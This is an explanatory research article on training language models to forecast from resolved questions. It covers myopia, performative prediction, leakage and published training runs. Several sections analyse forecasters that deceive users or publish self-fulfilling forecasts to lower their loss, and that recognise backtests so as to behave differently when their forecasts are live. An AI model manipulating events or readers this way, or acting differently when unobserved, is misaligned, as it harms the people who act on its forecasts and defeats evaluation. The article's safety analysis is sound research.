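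The last axis is how the forecaster reasons about copies of itself. A causal forecaster considers only the effects of its own answer. An acausal one also treats its answer as evidence of what its copies will answer, since they run the same computation. It might therefore accept a worse score on its own question if doing so was evidence that its copies were making similar sacrifices that helped it. Such a forecaster could influence events over a long period even if each copy was myopic.

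### Does gradient descent favour one question at a time?

In the discussion under his post on counterfactual oracles, Wei Dai argued that gradient descent should make a model myopic. In each episode, here one question, the gradient pushes the model away from parameters that increase the loss on that question in order to reduce the loss on a later one. If some parameter controls how far ahead the model optimizes, training should keep lowering it until the model optimizes only for the current question.

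Evan Hubinger doubted this for two reasons. First, non-myopic models might be simpler or easier for training to find, so training could produce them even though nothing rewards looking ahead. Second, reinforcement learning relies on a strict boundary between episodes. The discount factor, which sets how much a later reward counts compared with an earlier one, applies only within an episode. A model that has learned to plan ahead within episodes may keep planning past the boundary when, in the real world, its actions in one episode affect the next.

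Dai replied that he had been thinking of supervised learning, where an episode may have no steps to plan across. Forecasting agents are closer to Hubinger's case. For example, agents in *Forecast-Dojo* can make up to 200 tool calls before they submit a probability, which creates an incentive to learn to plan.

Dai's argument also requires that looking ahead make the model less accurate on the current question, which it needn't do on resolved questions. If the answers don't affect which questions come next, a far-sighted model gains nothing by sacrificing accuracy on resolved questions, so it answers as well as a myopic one and gets the same updates. In a comment under *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, one of its two authors took a similar view, saying that myopia was more likely than not to arise by default, but that no gradient pushed towards it and nobody could yet guarantee it or test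 for it. Another commenter was working on a test for language models, but the main experiment was unfinished and covered only one definition of myopia.

Simplicity may favour honesty more directly. To exploit its influence, a model must estimate the probabilities and then calculate which report would score best, whereas an honest model needs only the first step. Since the second step never improves the score on resolved questions, Rubi and Johannes see some reason to expect training to produce a model that skips it. This seems the best argument that training on the past leads to honest forecasts, but it remains a conjecture about what is simple for a neural network. It may also be weaker for a pretrained language model, which has already learned a good deal about how readers react.

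Even an honest forecaster could come to publish 90% for the bank if developers repeatedly refit it to the outcomes of its published forecasts, as in the supplier example. The post *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* shows that such methods lead to self-fulfilling forecasts. With the curve above, refitting moves any starting forecast above 60% towards 90% and any below 60% towards 10%, so whether the bank is likely to fail depends on the starting forecast.

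### When ignoring the consequences makes a forecast wrong

A consequence-blind forecaster does not try to influence events, but its published forecasts can still influence them, and then it may be wrong. How wrong depends on how readers react. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives two simple models. Let q be the probability of the event if nobody publishes a forecast, and p the published forecast. In the first model, which the paper calls drift, the probability moves part of the way towards the forecast:

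αp + (1 − α)q.

The parts supplier from earlier fits this model, with q = 0.20 and α = 0.4. If the forecaster publishes q, the formula also gives q, so a consequence-blind forecaster is exactly right about the supplier.

In the second model, reversion, a confident forecast makes the event less predictable. For example, supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win may not bother to vote. The probability becomes

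0.5w + (1 − w)q, where w = 4(p − 0.5)².

Suppose the candidate has a 90% chance of winning if nobody publishes a forecast. If a consequence-blind forecaster publishes 90%, the chance of winning falls to about 64%. The self-fulfilling forecast is about 78%. The expected Brier loss is 0.29 for the consequence-blind forecast and 0.17 for the self-fulfilling one.

A backtest, in which a model forecasts resolved questions as if from an earlier date, cannot reveal this error because past voters never saw the forecast. People can also react by changing the evidence a model relies on. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes customers who alter their financial details to get a better result from a credit-risk model, and the model may then stop working.

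Sometimes no published probability can be right, as with the shortage that a government prevents whenever the forecast is high enough. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* gives another example, the "prophet's dilemma", in which policymakers introduce social distancing only if the forecast probability of a wave of Covid-19 infections is above 50%, and distancing prevents the wave. A forecaster can avoid the problem by forecasting each case separately, predicting few infections if policymakers introduce distancing and many if they don't. Both forecasts are correct whatever anyone publishes, because publishing a forecast affects infections only through the policy.

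Conditional forecasts also let the forecaster influence which action people choose. Hudson gives an example from Othman and Sandholm. A user wants a certain outcome, which has a 50% chance under one action and a 25% chance under another. If the forecaster is honest, the user chooses the first action, and the forecaster's expected logarithmic score is −0.69. If it falsely gives the outcome a 20% chance under the first action, the user chooses the second, where the outcome is more predictable, and the forecaster's expected score improves to −0.56. Training on resolved questions would not reward this lie, since the action was chosen before the forecast. But it would not show whether the model would tell the lie to a user who had yet to decide.

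### A predictor that knows its effects but has no stake in them

Bengio and colleagues want a predictor that takes account of its effects without preferring any of them. Their predictor, part of a design called Scientist AI, learns to answer questions about what would happen if someone published a given forecast. Developers could ask it how likely a run would be if the newspaper published 10%, and then ask the same about 90%. Surrounding software, which they call a scaffold, looks for a forecast p that satisfies

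p = Q(run | do(publish p)),

where Q is the predictor's answer if the newspaper publishes p.

For the bank, 10%, 60% and 90% all satisfy this condition. The scaffold chooses among them chiefly for safety, so it should publish 10%. It follows explicit rules in code that people can audit, whereas an error-minimising forecaster would make the choice where people can't see it. If no forecast satisfies the condition, the scaffold can publish one that comes close. A guardrail also uses the predictor to estimate the harm that releasing an answer would cause, and withholds the answer if the risk is too high.

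The design still needs a predictor that doesn't bias its answers to steer events. Bengio and colleagues argue that such steering requires many coordinated errors, that few possible predictors make them, and that no training signal favors those predictors. They prove that the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. They argue that C and R are small but do not prove it.

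Bengio and colleagues use an example to show what they mean by a training process that does not favour particular consequences. A number moves one step left or right at a time, and the chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast, as long as that is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in this range comes true, so accuracy cannot determine which one the predictor gives. A predictor could therefore steer the number towards 10 by forecasting a 75% chance of a step to the right whenever the number was below 10 and a 25% chance whenever it was above. Bengio and colleagues require the predictor to treat left and right as mirror images, because nothing in its prior knowledge distinguishes them. This rules out steering towards 10 from every starting point, but not steering towards 0, which is its own mirror image.

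This only partly reassures someone who fine-tunes a language model on resolved questions. Bengio and colleagues do not start from a pretrained language model, because they think training on human text can lead a model to imitate human drives. They also mark every statement in the training data as either an observed fact or something somebody said. Their rarity argument covers harms that require many errors or very large ones, but a published 90% forecast of a bank run could cause the run without being an error. In their design, the scaffold and guardrail are supposed to prevent that, and an ordinary forecaster has neither. They have not yet built the full system, and they concede that their invariance condition is hard to check from a model's behaviour.

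### Telling a backtest from a live question

An error-minimising forecaster survives training on resolved questions only if it answers them honestly. If it mistook a question about a past bank for a live one and reported 100%, its expected loss would be 0.90 instead of 0.09, and training would push strongly against that behaviour. It must therefore either recognise backtests or assume that nobody is reading its forecasts unless it sees signs that someone is.

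A forecaster could detect in several ways that its questions are live. Afifi and colleagues' model searched the web through a date filter, while a model answering live questions may have no filter. The wording of the prompt or the available tools may differ between training and deployment, and a live prompt may identify who will receive the forecast. A model might also find its own earlier forecasts in the news. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which models detected that they were being evaluated, and possibly that they were being trained.

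A model that knew roughly where its own knowledge ended could also recognise a backtest, because the simulated forecast date would be earlier. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) estimates where a model's training data ends by testing what it knows about recent events. Developers might tell the model to ignore everything after the simulated date, and *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) has a benchmark that tests whether this works. It uses 900 historical events, 100 from each century since the thirteenth, and keeps only events that the model can date correctly. The model then has to answer as though it knew nothing after a given year. But a model that passed might still know that the date was false.

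Questions from after the knowledge cutoff are harder for the model to classify as resolved or live, because it remembers neither kind's outcome. A dishonest report has a better expected score than an honest one only if the forecaster is sure enough that people will read it, and how sure depends on the event. In the bank example, the forecaster has to be about 96% sure that depositors will read its report before 100% scores better than 10%. In the supplier example, a report of 0% scores better than the honest 20% once the forecaster is more than 50% sure that lenders will read it.

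Developers can make it harder for the model to tell live questions from backtests by using the same prompt, tools and date filter for both, and by not mentioning readers. Sealing a random selection of live forecasts and training only on those would go further, because the model could not tell which forecasts people will read. With either method, good backtest results are weak evidence of safety, because a forecaster that exploits its influence only when it has some would do as well as one that never does.

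### What experiments have tested

No one appears to have published a direct test of whether language models trained on resolved questions exploit influence over events when they are later given it. The closest experiments used much simpler learners.

Krueger and colleagues built a small prediction problem with two random targets that both average zero, so the best forecast for each is 0. But forecasting more than 0.5 for one of them removes the randomness from the other at the next step, which reduces future loss. A learner fails the test if it makes a worse forecast now to reduce its later loss. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent passed, but failure became common when the researchers added population-based training, which repeatedly replaced the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth.

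In the second test, an agent played a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self, with its discount factor set to zero so that it was supposed to care only about its immediate reward. Some agents trained with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, still learned to cooperate with their future selves, which means that a zero discount factor did not guarantee myopia. However, both tests let the learner influence its data during training, so they don't show how a model trained only on the past would behave later.

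Hudson's experiment used a simulated user who chose among eight actions after reading a model's forecasts of their outcomes. Hudson first taught models to influence the choice by rewarding them for it. He then removed that part of the training signal, which he compares to training only on historical data. Manipulation decreased, which suggests that training without this reward can partly undo a learned habit of manipulation. Training two different forecasts from the same model against each other reduced manipulation faster and further. But models in this toy environment had no information about whether their forecasts could affect the user, so the experiment could not detect a model that manipulates only when it has that influence. Training models on historical data first made no major difference to Hudson's results.

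A direct test could start with a language model trained only on resolved questions, with every channel closed. The testers would write questions about invented banks, suppliers and elections, with enough evidence to estimate both the probability of the event and how readers would react. Each question would come in three versions. In one the event is already over, in another it is still open but nobody will see the forecast, and in the third readers will see it. All three kinds of forecaster should give the same answers to the first two versions. Their answers to the third should differ:

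| Question, with readers | Consequence-blind | Honest about its effects | Error-minimising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank with a 10% risk if nobody reads | 10% | 10%, 60% or 90% | 100% |
| Supplier with a 20% risk if nobody reads | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Candidate with a 90% chance if nobody reads | 90% | 78% | 70% |

The testers would compare forecasts rather than scores, so they would not need to wait for outcomes, and differences this large should show up with a modest number of questions. They would also have to ask the model separately what would happen after each possible forecast, because if it cannot work that out, an unchanged forecast may reflect a lack of ability rather than consequence-blindness. Running the same questions on the model from before its forecasting training would show whether that training had changed anything. Testing another copy, trained with rewards for published forecasts,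 would confirm that the test can detect a model that exploits its influence.

A model might still recognise invented questions as a test and answer as if nobody were reading. The testers could check for this by varying how openly the prompt mentions readers, and by asking the model how likely it thinks anyone is to act on its forecast. If the model gives the same forecast whether it believes or doubts that the audience is real, that is much better evidence of consequence-blindness than any score on past questions.

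## Running the training on resolved questions, and how many there are

To train a forecaster on resolved questions, developers have to limit the model to information from before the answer was known, score the probability it gives, and then test it on questions from a later period. A university group has the resources to do this. Suitable questions are harder to find, because the events must have happened after the model's knowledge cutoff but before the training run.

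### From a Polymarket question to an update

For each of their 10,000 Polymarket questions, Turtel and colleagues recorded when it opened, when it was due to close, and when and how it resolved. They picked a simulated forecast date at random between the opening and the scheduled close. A sixty-day question might get a date fifty days before its close or two days before, so training covers both long and short forecasts. They searched for news headlines from before the simulated date and added them to the prompt. Such searches can return later news, so developers also need filters to remove it.

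The model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning before it answers. A response without a readable probability got a reward of −1, the same as a forecast that was certain and wrong. In the runs with extra safeguards, the trainers deducted points for gibberish, stray passages in other languages and missing explanations. The trainers updated the model after each question, taking the questions in date order. A run took about three days on eight H100 graphics processors.

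Turtel and colleagues call this online training, because the model gets each outcome as soon as the simulated calendar reaches it. But all the questions had resolved before the run began, so this is still training on resolved questions.

The test used 1,265 further questions, each with a simulated forecast date after every training question had resolved. This is stricter than just holding back some questions or splitting them by forecast date. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) split by forecast date, training on forecasts dated up to 30 January 2025 and testing on forecasts dated from 1 February. Some of the forecasts were about events several weeks ahead, so some training outcomes may date from the test period.

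### How noisy outcomes can teach overconfidence

A single outcome is weak evidence about whether a forecast was good. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, gives the example of rolling a die. The right forecast for a six is one in six, but if a six comes up, a rollout with a forecast of 100% gets the best reward.

Levy tested how much this matters using school maths problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. One copy of a small model earned rewards for getting close to the answer. For a second copy, Levy treated the answer as a probability, flipped a simulated coin weighted to match, and rewarded the model for getting close to the result. A third copy earned rewards only for writing its answer in the right format. The coin-flip copy ended up closer to the first copy in one run and closer to the third in another run with different flips. A model can therefore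 learn from outcomes alone, but how much it learned here depended on luck.

Training on more questions reduces the effect of luck. If a certain kind of event happens 20% of the time, it takes about 60 outcomes to estimate that rate to within ten percentage points. Real questions are never similar enough for a model to learn by just counting outcomes, so it needs many more.

How the trainer turns rewards into updates also matters. Most of these runs use a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. Its standard version subtracts the question's average reward from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the question's rewards. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening, and half the rollouts report 10% while half report 0%. The table shows how the update treats the reports of 0%.

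| Outcome | Chance | Reward for reporting 0, compared with the average | The same, divided by the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 90% | +0.005 | +1 |
| Yes | 10% | −0.095 | −1 |
| Average over both | | −0.005 | +0.8 |

Without the division, reporting 0 does worse on average than reporting 10%, as it should under a proper scoring rule. The division makes a rare large loss count for no more than a common small gain, so training favours the overconfident report of 0 even though the reward is still a proper score.

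Turtel and colleagues saw this happen. After standard GRPO training, 39.3% of their model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them exactly 0 or 1. When they left out the division, 7.9% were in those ranges. Mantic also left it out. Levy describes the standard version, which includes the division, and this may explain part of the trouble with the coin flips.

Levy's solution was to replace the outcome with a market price. The model trained on the 512 open Polymarket questions with the highest trading volume and was rewarded for matching the current price. A model with 1.5 billion parameters came closer to the market's probabilities than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. This method removes most of the noise and the wait for questions to resolve. As long as the trainers record the price before the model makes its forecast, the model also can't increase its reward by influencing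 the event, even though the event is still open. But the model learns to imitate the market, including its mistakes, and Levy measured success by the same prices.

### One pass through the questions, or several

Turtel and colleagues used each question only once, so the model made its forecast before any update on that question and had to rely on the evidence. If it saw the question again, it might remember the answer.

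If 20 of 100 questions resolved yes and the evidence on each supports a forecast of 20%, a model that cannot tell them apart does best by reporting 20% for all of them, at an average loss of 0.16. A model that has memorised which 20 resolved yes can report 100% for those and 0% for the rest, which brings its loss to 0. Repeated passes over the questions therefore reward memorising, and they also train the model to report 0% or 100% on evidence that supports neither. If it then reported 0% for new questions of the same kind, its average loss would be 0.20, which is worse than the 0.16 it would get by reporting 20% for all of them.

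Turtel and colleagues say that repeated passes over the same questions lead to severe over-fitting, though they give no figures. Other developers have repeated questions without obvious harm. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* describes OpenForecaster, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with five passes over about 54,000 questions. It still improved on questions from a later period. Its developers also found no notable difference between training in date order and in random order.

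The type of question may explain the different results. With a yes-or-no question, every reward reveals the answer, because forecasts on one side of the average score better than those on the other. OpenForecaster mostly answered questions such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine. If none of its eight rollouts named the right person, the rewards didn't reveal who it was, so there was less to memorise. A developer who wants to reuse questions can hold out a small set from a later period and stop training when the score on that set gets worse.

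### How much the training improved the forecasts

Before training, Turtel and colleagues' model had a Brier score of 0.215 on the 1,265 test questions. The best model trained on the 10,000 Polymarket questions scored 0.199. Turtel and colleagues trained it with ReMax, which subtracts a learned baseline from each reward and doesn't divide by the rewards' spread. They then added 100,000 questions written by a language model to the training set, used ReMax again, and combined seven forecasts for each test question, which lowered the score to 0.190.

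OpenAI's o1, a much larger reasoning model, scored 0.202 on the same questions. The lead over o1 is statistically significant, but only narrowly. Polymarket's prices at the times of the forecasts scored 0.151, so training closed about 40% of the gap between the original model and the market. The larger run changed both the number of questions and the number of forecasts, so the improvement from 0.199 to 0.190 doesn't show how much the generated questions helped.

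In a simulation, the model bet on every test question and made $52 on stakes of $433, compared with $39 for o1. Nearly all of the profit came from questions to which the market gave a probability between 40% and 60%. Even simulated profits give people a reason to act on a model's forecasts. Real bets would also move the market's public odds, and the forecasts could then reach people who had never seen the model.

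The *Future-as-Label* run used only 5,120 training questions but a larger model, Qwen3-32B. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's Brier score fell from 0.247, hardly better than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% to every question, to 0.179. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211 without this training. The trained model's calibration error, the typical gap between its stated probabilities and how often the events happened, also fell, from 0.22 to 0.10. A good part of the improvement may therefore have come from learning how confident to be, and less from learning more about each event.

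### Research before the run or during it

Headlines provide little evidence. In Mantic's training run, which Thinking Machines published, research agents gathered material on each question before training began, and the trainers stored it in a fixed prompt. The model, OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b, then described several scenarios for when the event might happen. Software combined these into a probability that the event would happen before the deadline.

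Mantic used a score on which answering 50% to every question earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Without the stored research and the scenario tools, the model gained 3 points instead of 7. Most of the events in such tournaments don't happen, so a forecaster can score above 0 by giving the same low probability to every question. Answering 18.8% each time, the rate of yes answers in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3.

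The test questions came from a tournament in the second quarter of 2025, in the middle of the period the training questions covered. The model had not trained on the test questions, but it had trained on outcomes from later in the year, which may have taught it how some of the tournament's events turned out. Mantic did not use the autumn 2025 tournament because its questions separated strong and weak forecasters less well. That tournament would also have overlapped with the training period, which ran to December, so a tournament from 2026 would be a better test.

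Afifi's team let the model do its own research during training, so the reward could affect how it searched as well as how it used what it found. Their agent, built on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, had up to ten turns per question, in which it could run at most three web searches, read pages and look up financial data up to the simulated forecast date. It researched each of the 2,113 training questions eight times, for a total of nearly 17,000 attempts. After training, it made 2.25 search attempts per question, down from 3.8, and answered nearly every question, up from 79%. Its calibration error fell by 31%.

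On 265 test questions, the trained agent scored 0.254 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256, a gap far too small to show which is better. In the test by Turtel and colleagues, a difference of 0.011 over 1,265 questions was only just significant. If the forecasts here varied about as much, establishing a difference of 0.002 would take between 20,000 and 40,000 questions.

Both scores are also slightly worse than the 0.250 that anyone could get by answering 50% to every question. Afifi and colleagues had made the questions hard by removing those with market prices near 0% or 100%, but the market still scored 0.189 on the rest. With the market price hidden, neither model was a useful forecaster on these questions. The stronger argument for the trained agent is its price, about one cent per question compared with 24 cents for Opus.

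Stored research has some advantages for a developer mainly concerned about influence over events. The trainers can check all the evidence once before the run starts, and every rollout gets the same material. The model also needs no internet connection, so it has fewer ways to reach the recorded answers or the grader. However, its forecasts are limited by the stored evidence, and it never learns to look for what is missing. An agent that searches during training can learn this, but each search could let in later information.

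| Model | Training questions | Evidence | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 10,000 from Polymarket, then 100,000 generated ones as well | Headlines in the prompt | 1,265 later Polymarket questions |
| Qwen3-32B | 5,120 generated | News in the prompt | 500 generated and 293 Metaculus questions, forecast from February 2025 |
| Qwen3-8B (OpenForecaster) | 52,183 generated, about 2,000 from Metaculus | News extracts in the prompt | 302 generated questions, May to August 2025 |
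| gpt-oss-120b (Mantic) | About 10,000 generated | Research in the prompt | A tournament from within the training period |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 2,113 from Polymarket | The agent's own searches | 265 later Polymarket questions |

The scores from these runs are not comparable, because the questions differ in difficulty. The market's score was 0.151 on one set of Polymarket questions and 0.189 on another.

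### Questions written from the news

Three of the five runs relied mainly or entirely on generated questions. *OpenForecaster*, a post by the developers of the model, calls training data the main bottleneck. Prediction markets depend on people to write their questions, so the supply grows slowly. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) looks at Manifold, where anyone can post a question and bet play money on it. In the second half of 2024, between 1,000 and 6,000 of its questions resolved each month. But these included questions such as "Will I lift weights today?", and more than half had fewer than twelve forecasters. Developers often remove questions with few forecasters, but this also removes many good ones, especially those that resolve quickly.

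The OpenForecaster team got around the shortage by turning news articles into questions. They collected 248,321 articles from five outlets and had one language model write three questions about each, 744,963 in all. A second model rejected 60% of these, usually because the article didn't clearly establish the answer, and then picked the best remaining question for each article. It also rewrote questions that gave away their own answers. After further filtering by answer type and date, 52,183 questions remained (7% of the original total). This training set, called OpenForesight, cost about $2,200 to make.

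Filtering mattered more than the number of questions. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse, probably because many contained the answer and taught it to look for that. The model did better with 10,000 fully filtered questions than with 30,000 filtered only for leaked answers. The later conference version of the paper, *Curating the Future*, therefore makes careful curation central to the method. More questions did help once they were good. Llama-3.1-8B, which had not already been through reinforcement learning, kept improving as the team trained it on larger parts of OpenForesight.

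Generated questions can also be accurate enough to train on. A language model that read the source article gave the recorded answer to 95% of the OpenForesight questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) generated 1,499 questions, waited several months and resolved them automatically. They estimate that about 96% were clear and verifiable, a higher rate than for Metaculus questions. But if 5% of yes-or-no answers were wrong at random, a model would get its best score by reporting 5% for events that were certain not to happen.

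A harder problem is that newspapers tend to report unusual events. Paleka and colleagues point out that an article might say that schools in Nevada are closing this week, but hardly any article says that schools in Washington are staying open. If a language model turns such articles into yes-or-no questions, too many of the answers are yes, and a forecaster can learn to expect unusual events. Adding altered versions of the questions that resolve the other way partly corrects this. Asking for a name instead of a yes or no also helps, but a question about who will be confirmed as prime minister by 17 July still implies that somebody will be confirmed by then.

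*Future-as-Label* addresses this by having one model write each question using only articles from before the simulated forecast date, and another look up what happened. This prevents the first model from favouring events it knows occurred, but it still chooses its topics from the news. The trainers also discard any question that the second model cannot resolve with confidence. This may remove more questions whose answer is no than questions whose answer is yes, since there is often no article confirming that an event didn't happen.

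The choice of outlets and answer types narrows the range of questions further. Forbes and the *Hindustan Times* supplied 76% of the articles behind OpenForesight, and about 45% of the answers were people's names. Prediction markets have their own biases. In a set of questions that Paleka and colleagues examined, 468 of the 914 from Polymarket were about sport. The OpenForecaster team found that training only on generated questions with short written answers did not improve the model on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, while training only on yes-or-no questions barely helped it with written answers. A mixture gave the best overall results.

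Generated questions may be better for the safeguard in one respect. If a language model writes a question after the event, nobody can have published odds on that exact question before the event, as Polymarket does for its questions, so earlier forecasts are less likely to have influenced an obscure event. This makes little difference for an election, because people will have published many forecasts of it anyway.

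Financial markets offer far more questions than newspapers do. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) describes agents that research stocks and forecast their returns, using the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. A year has about 250 trading days, so it could supply around 125,000 questions. The last training outcome was on 29 December 2023 and the first test forecast was on 1 May 2025, a much wider gap than in any of the runs above. But many stocks rise and fall together, and skill at forecasting them may not carry over to politics or science.

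### The months between the cutoff and the training run

Language models can write more questions about the period between the forecasting model's knowledge cutoff and the start of training, but they cannot make that period longer. Paleka and colleagues found that it is getting shorter, because developers now release models sooner after the cutoff and replace them sooner after release.

A model may also know about events from a few months after its stated cutoff, so Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving out the first few months. Suppose a model has a stated cutoff of 1 January and the developers start training on 1 July. If they leave out January and February as a buffer and keep June for the test, three of the six months remain for training, from 1 March to 31 May.

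If half of Manifold's resolved questions have enough forecasters, the site supplies 500 to 3,000 such questions a month. Three months would yield 1,500 to 9,000, before the developers remove the personal and badly worded ones. Even 9,000 is fewer than the 10,000 questions Turtel and colleagues started with.

The loss is worse for long-range questions, because both the simulated forecast date and the outcome have to fall within the three months. The table shows how many days a forecast could start on and still resolve in time.

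| Time from forecast to outcome | Possible start dates for training, March to May | Possible start dates for the test, June |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 85 | 23 |
| 14 days | 78 | 16 |
| 30 days | 62 | 0 |
| 60 days | 32 | 0 |
| 90 days | 2 | 0 |
| 180 days | 0 | 0 |

The developers could train on some forecasts that look two months ahead, but they could not test whether the model had improved at them. Users may still ask about next year's election, and Paleka and colleagues warn that success on short-term forecasts may not carry over to longer-term ones. They add that training in date order makes this worse, because by the time the model reaches a question, it has already learned from events shortly before that question.

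The OpenForecaster team looked for indirect evidence by asking their model about events up to 2028 and checking whether its forecasts contradicted one another. Contradictions fell by 15% on one measure and 4% on another, but forecasts can agree with each other and all be wrong. A short window provides no training or testing for long-range forecasts, which have the greatest opportunity to influence events because they give readers the most time to act.

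Developers can lengthen the window, but each way of doing so has a cost:

- They can drop the buffer, which adds January and February. Some of the training questions may then test memory instead of forecasting.
- They can wait until 1 October, which extends the training period to the end of August and allows forecasts up to six months ahead. By then the model is nine months past its cutoff, and a better one may have replaced it.
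- They can start with an older model. Mantic had seventeen months of questions because gpt-oss-120b had an early cutoff, but before training it scored below all the leading models in the comparison.

A stricter developer might instead use only events from after the model's release, since its weights were fixed by then and cannot contain information about them. If the model in the example came out on 1 April, this would leave two months of events for training instead of three.

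The OpenForecaster team tested only on questions that resolved after Qwen3's release in April 2025, but they trained on earlier ones. Qwen3 has no official training cutoff, and when the team asked the model for its cutoff, it usually answered October 2023 or June 2024. They trained on questions that resolved from January 2024 to April 2025 and accepted that the model might already know some of the answers.

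A short window also contains few independent events. An election, a war or a financial crisis can decide hundreds of questions at once. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster in 2023 that assumes one candidate will win the 2024 American presidential election and adjusts all its forecasts for 2025 to match. It has an even chance of guessing right, and if it does, it will score better than a careful forecaster that allows for both winners. Training over a single period could reward the same kind of lucky guess.

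A standard formula from survey statistics gives an idea of how much this matters. If questions come in groups of m and the outcomes within a group have a correlation of ρ, then n questions contain about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 10,000 questions in groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.2, the result is about 2,100. Writing another 10,000 questions about the same events would make the groups larger but add little information. With groups of 40, the 20,000 questions would be worth about 2,300 independent ones. Asking the same question from several simulated dates has a similar limit, because it produces more forecasts but no new outcomes.

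Paleka and colleagues warn that backtesting may become impossible if developers start to update their models' knowledge continuously. Almost no past events would then be unknown to the model, so anyone who wanted to keep training it to forecast would have to use live questions.

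## Keeping later information out of the training and the test

Temporal leakage occurs when information from after the simulated forecast date reaches the model. It rewards the model for finding or remembering answers instead of forecasting them. It does not reward the model for influencing events, because the forecast still cannot change the outcome.

Suppose the evidence about a parts supplier supports a 20% risk of default, and the supplier later defaulted. One of eight rollouts finds a later article reporting the default, forecasts 100%, and gets a reward of 0. The other seven forecast 20% and get −0.64. The update makes the model more likely to look for such articles, which won't exist when it forecasts a live question. The model would still get an excellent score on a backtest that also let it find later articles.

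Leakage can also weaken the safeguard indirectly. An article from after the simulated date could give an error-minimising forecaster another way to recognise a backtest. Developers who cannot trust their backtests also have a good reason to move to live questions, where the outcome cannot leak because it hasn't happened yet, but the forecast may influence it.

### Later events in the model's weights

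Developers publish a knowledge cutoff to warn users that a model may be wrong about later events, but Paleka and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee that the model has no information about them. A version of GPT-4o from August 2024 gave its cutoff as October 2023 and denied having later information. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly stated that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had met in San Francisco on 15 November. The official announcement came only on 8 November, but newspapers had discussed a possible visit in October, so the date may have been a guess.

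A model can learn later facts from user ratings that developers collect after the main training text, or from its standing instructions. The instructions for Anthropic's Claude reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. A buffer of a few months after the cutoff prevents most of this leakage.

Some developers want to use older questions, whose outcomes may well be in the model's training data. In *TEMPO*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) try to train a model not to use information about later events. Before it reasons and answers, the model lists the factual claims its forecast relies on and dates each one. A separate language model checks whether the dates are plausible. Any claim dated after the simulated forecast date counts as leaked.

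The trainer then scores all the rollouts on a question together. If any of them contains a leaked claim, the trainer ignores accuracy in that update and gives each rollout a reward of exp(−0.5n), where n is its number of leaked claims. The reward is 1 with none, 0.61 with one and 0.37 with two. If each rollout has a 10% chance of containing a leaked claim, a group of eight is entirely clean only 43% of the time, so the model has to stop leaking almost completely before it is regularly rewarded for accuracy. Zhang and Stadie keep the two rewards separate because differences in accuracy would outweigh the leakage penalty in a weighted sum.

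The tests used two Qwen models, which ranked stocks by their returns, predicted athletes' salaries and predicted court decisions. The models could have read about all of these outcomes in pretraining. When they were only instructed to ignore later information, between 2% and 13% of their claims were leaked, compared with 0.6% to 3.7% after TEMPO training. On events from after the models' cutoffs, where they had nothing to remember, the checker flagged at most 0.7% of claims, so false alarms were rare. Removing leaked claims from each answer afterwards usually reduced leakage further, but it takes several extra steps for every forecast.

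However, TEMPO penalises only the claims that a model lists. A model's memory of how the stocks performed could influence its ranking without appearing in its list. Once the lists contain no penalised claims, the reward for accuracy would favour this. The stock results don't rule it out. The test covered the six months in which Covid-19 first hit the markets, and one trained model's rankings had an average correlation of about 0.25 with the actual returns. Before TEMPO training, the same model's average was about −0.05 on stocks from after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie attribute the difference to better reasoning from earlier evidence, but unlisted recall would also produce it. Testing the trained model on the later stocks would help to separate the two explanations.

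If TEMPO prevents hidden recall, developers could train on events from before the knowledge cutoff and so have far more questions. Training a forecaster this way would be risky until someone has shown that TEMPO prevents such recall.

### Old search results that contain new information

A model that searches the web can find an answer it does not remember. Many backtests rely on a search engine's date filter to prevent this. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's filter on 393 resolved Metaculus questions. For each question, the study ran 10 to 20 searches limited to pages dated before the question opened, and fetched about 100 pages. A language model then rated each page from 0 (no relevant later information) to 4 (the answer itself).

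A third of the pages contained later information. For 71% of the questions, at least one page gave strong evidence of the outcome, and for 41% at least one page gave the answer. DuckDuckGo's filter did worse, at 81% and 55%. The ratings are reasonably reliable. They matched human ratings on 76% of a sample of 134 pages, and most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings.

Several faults let this information through. One question from 2021 was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a missile database first published in 2017, but its owners had since added launches up to 2023. It also returned a 2016 article whose sidebar of related stories included one about a launch in December 2023. For a question about NATO, a page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined in 2023.

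A page can also reveal an answer by leaving something out. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, Google returned a timeline of their conflicts up to 2025 that listed no war. A filter that only checks for explicit statements of the answer would miss this leak.

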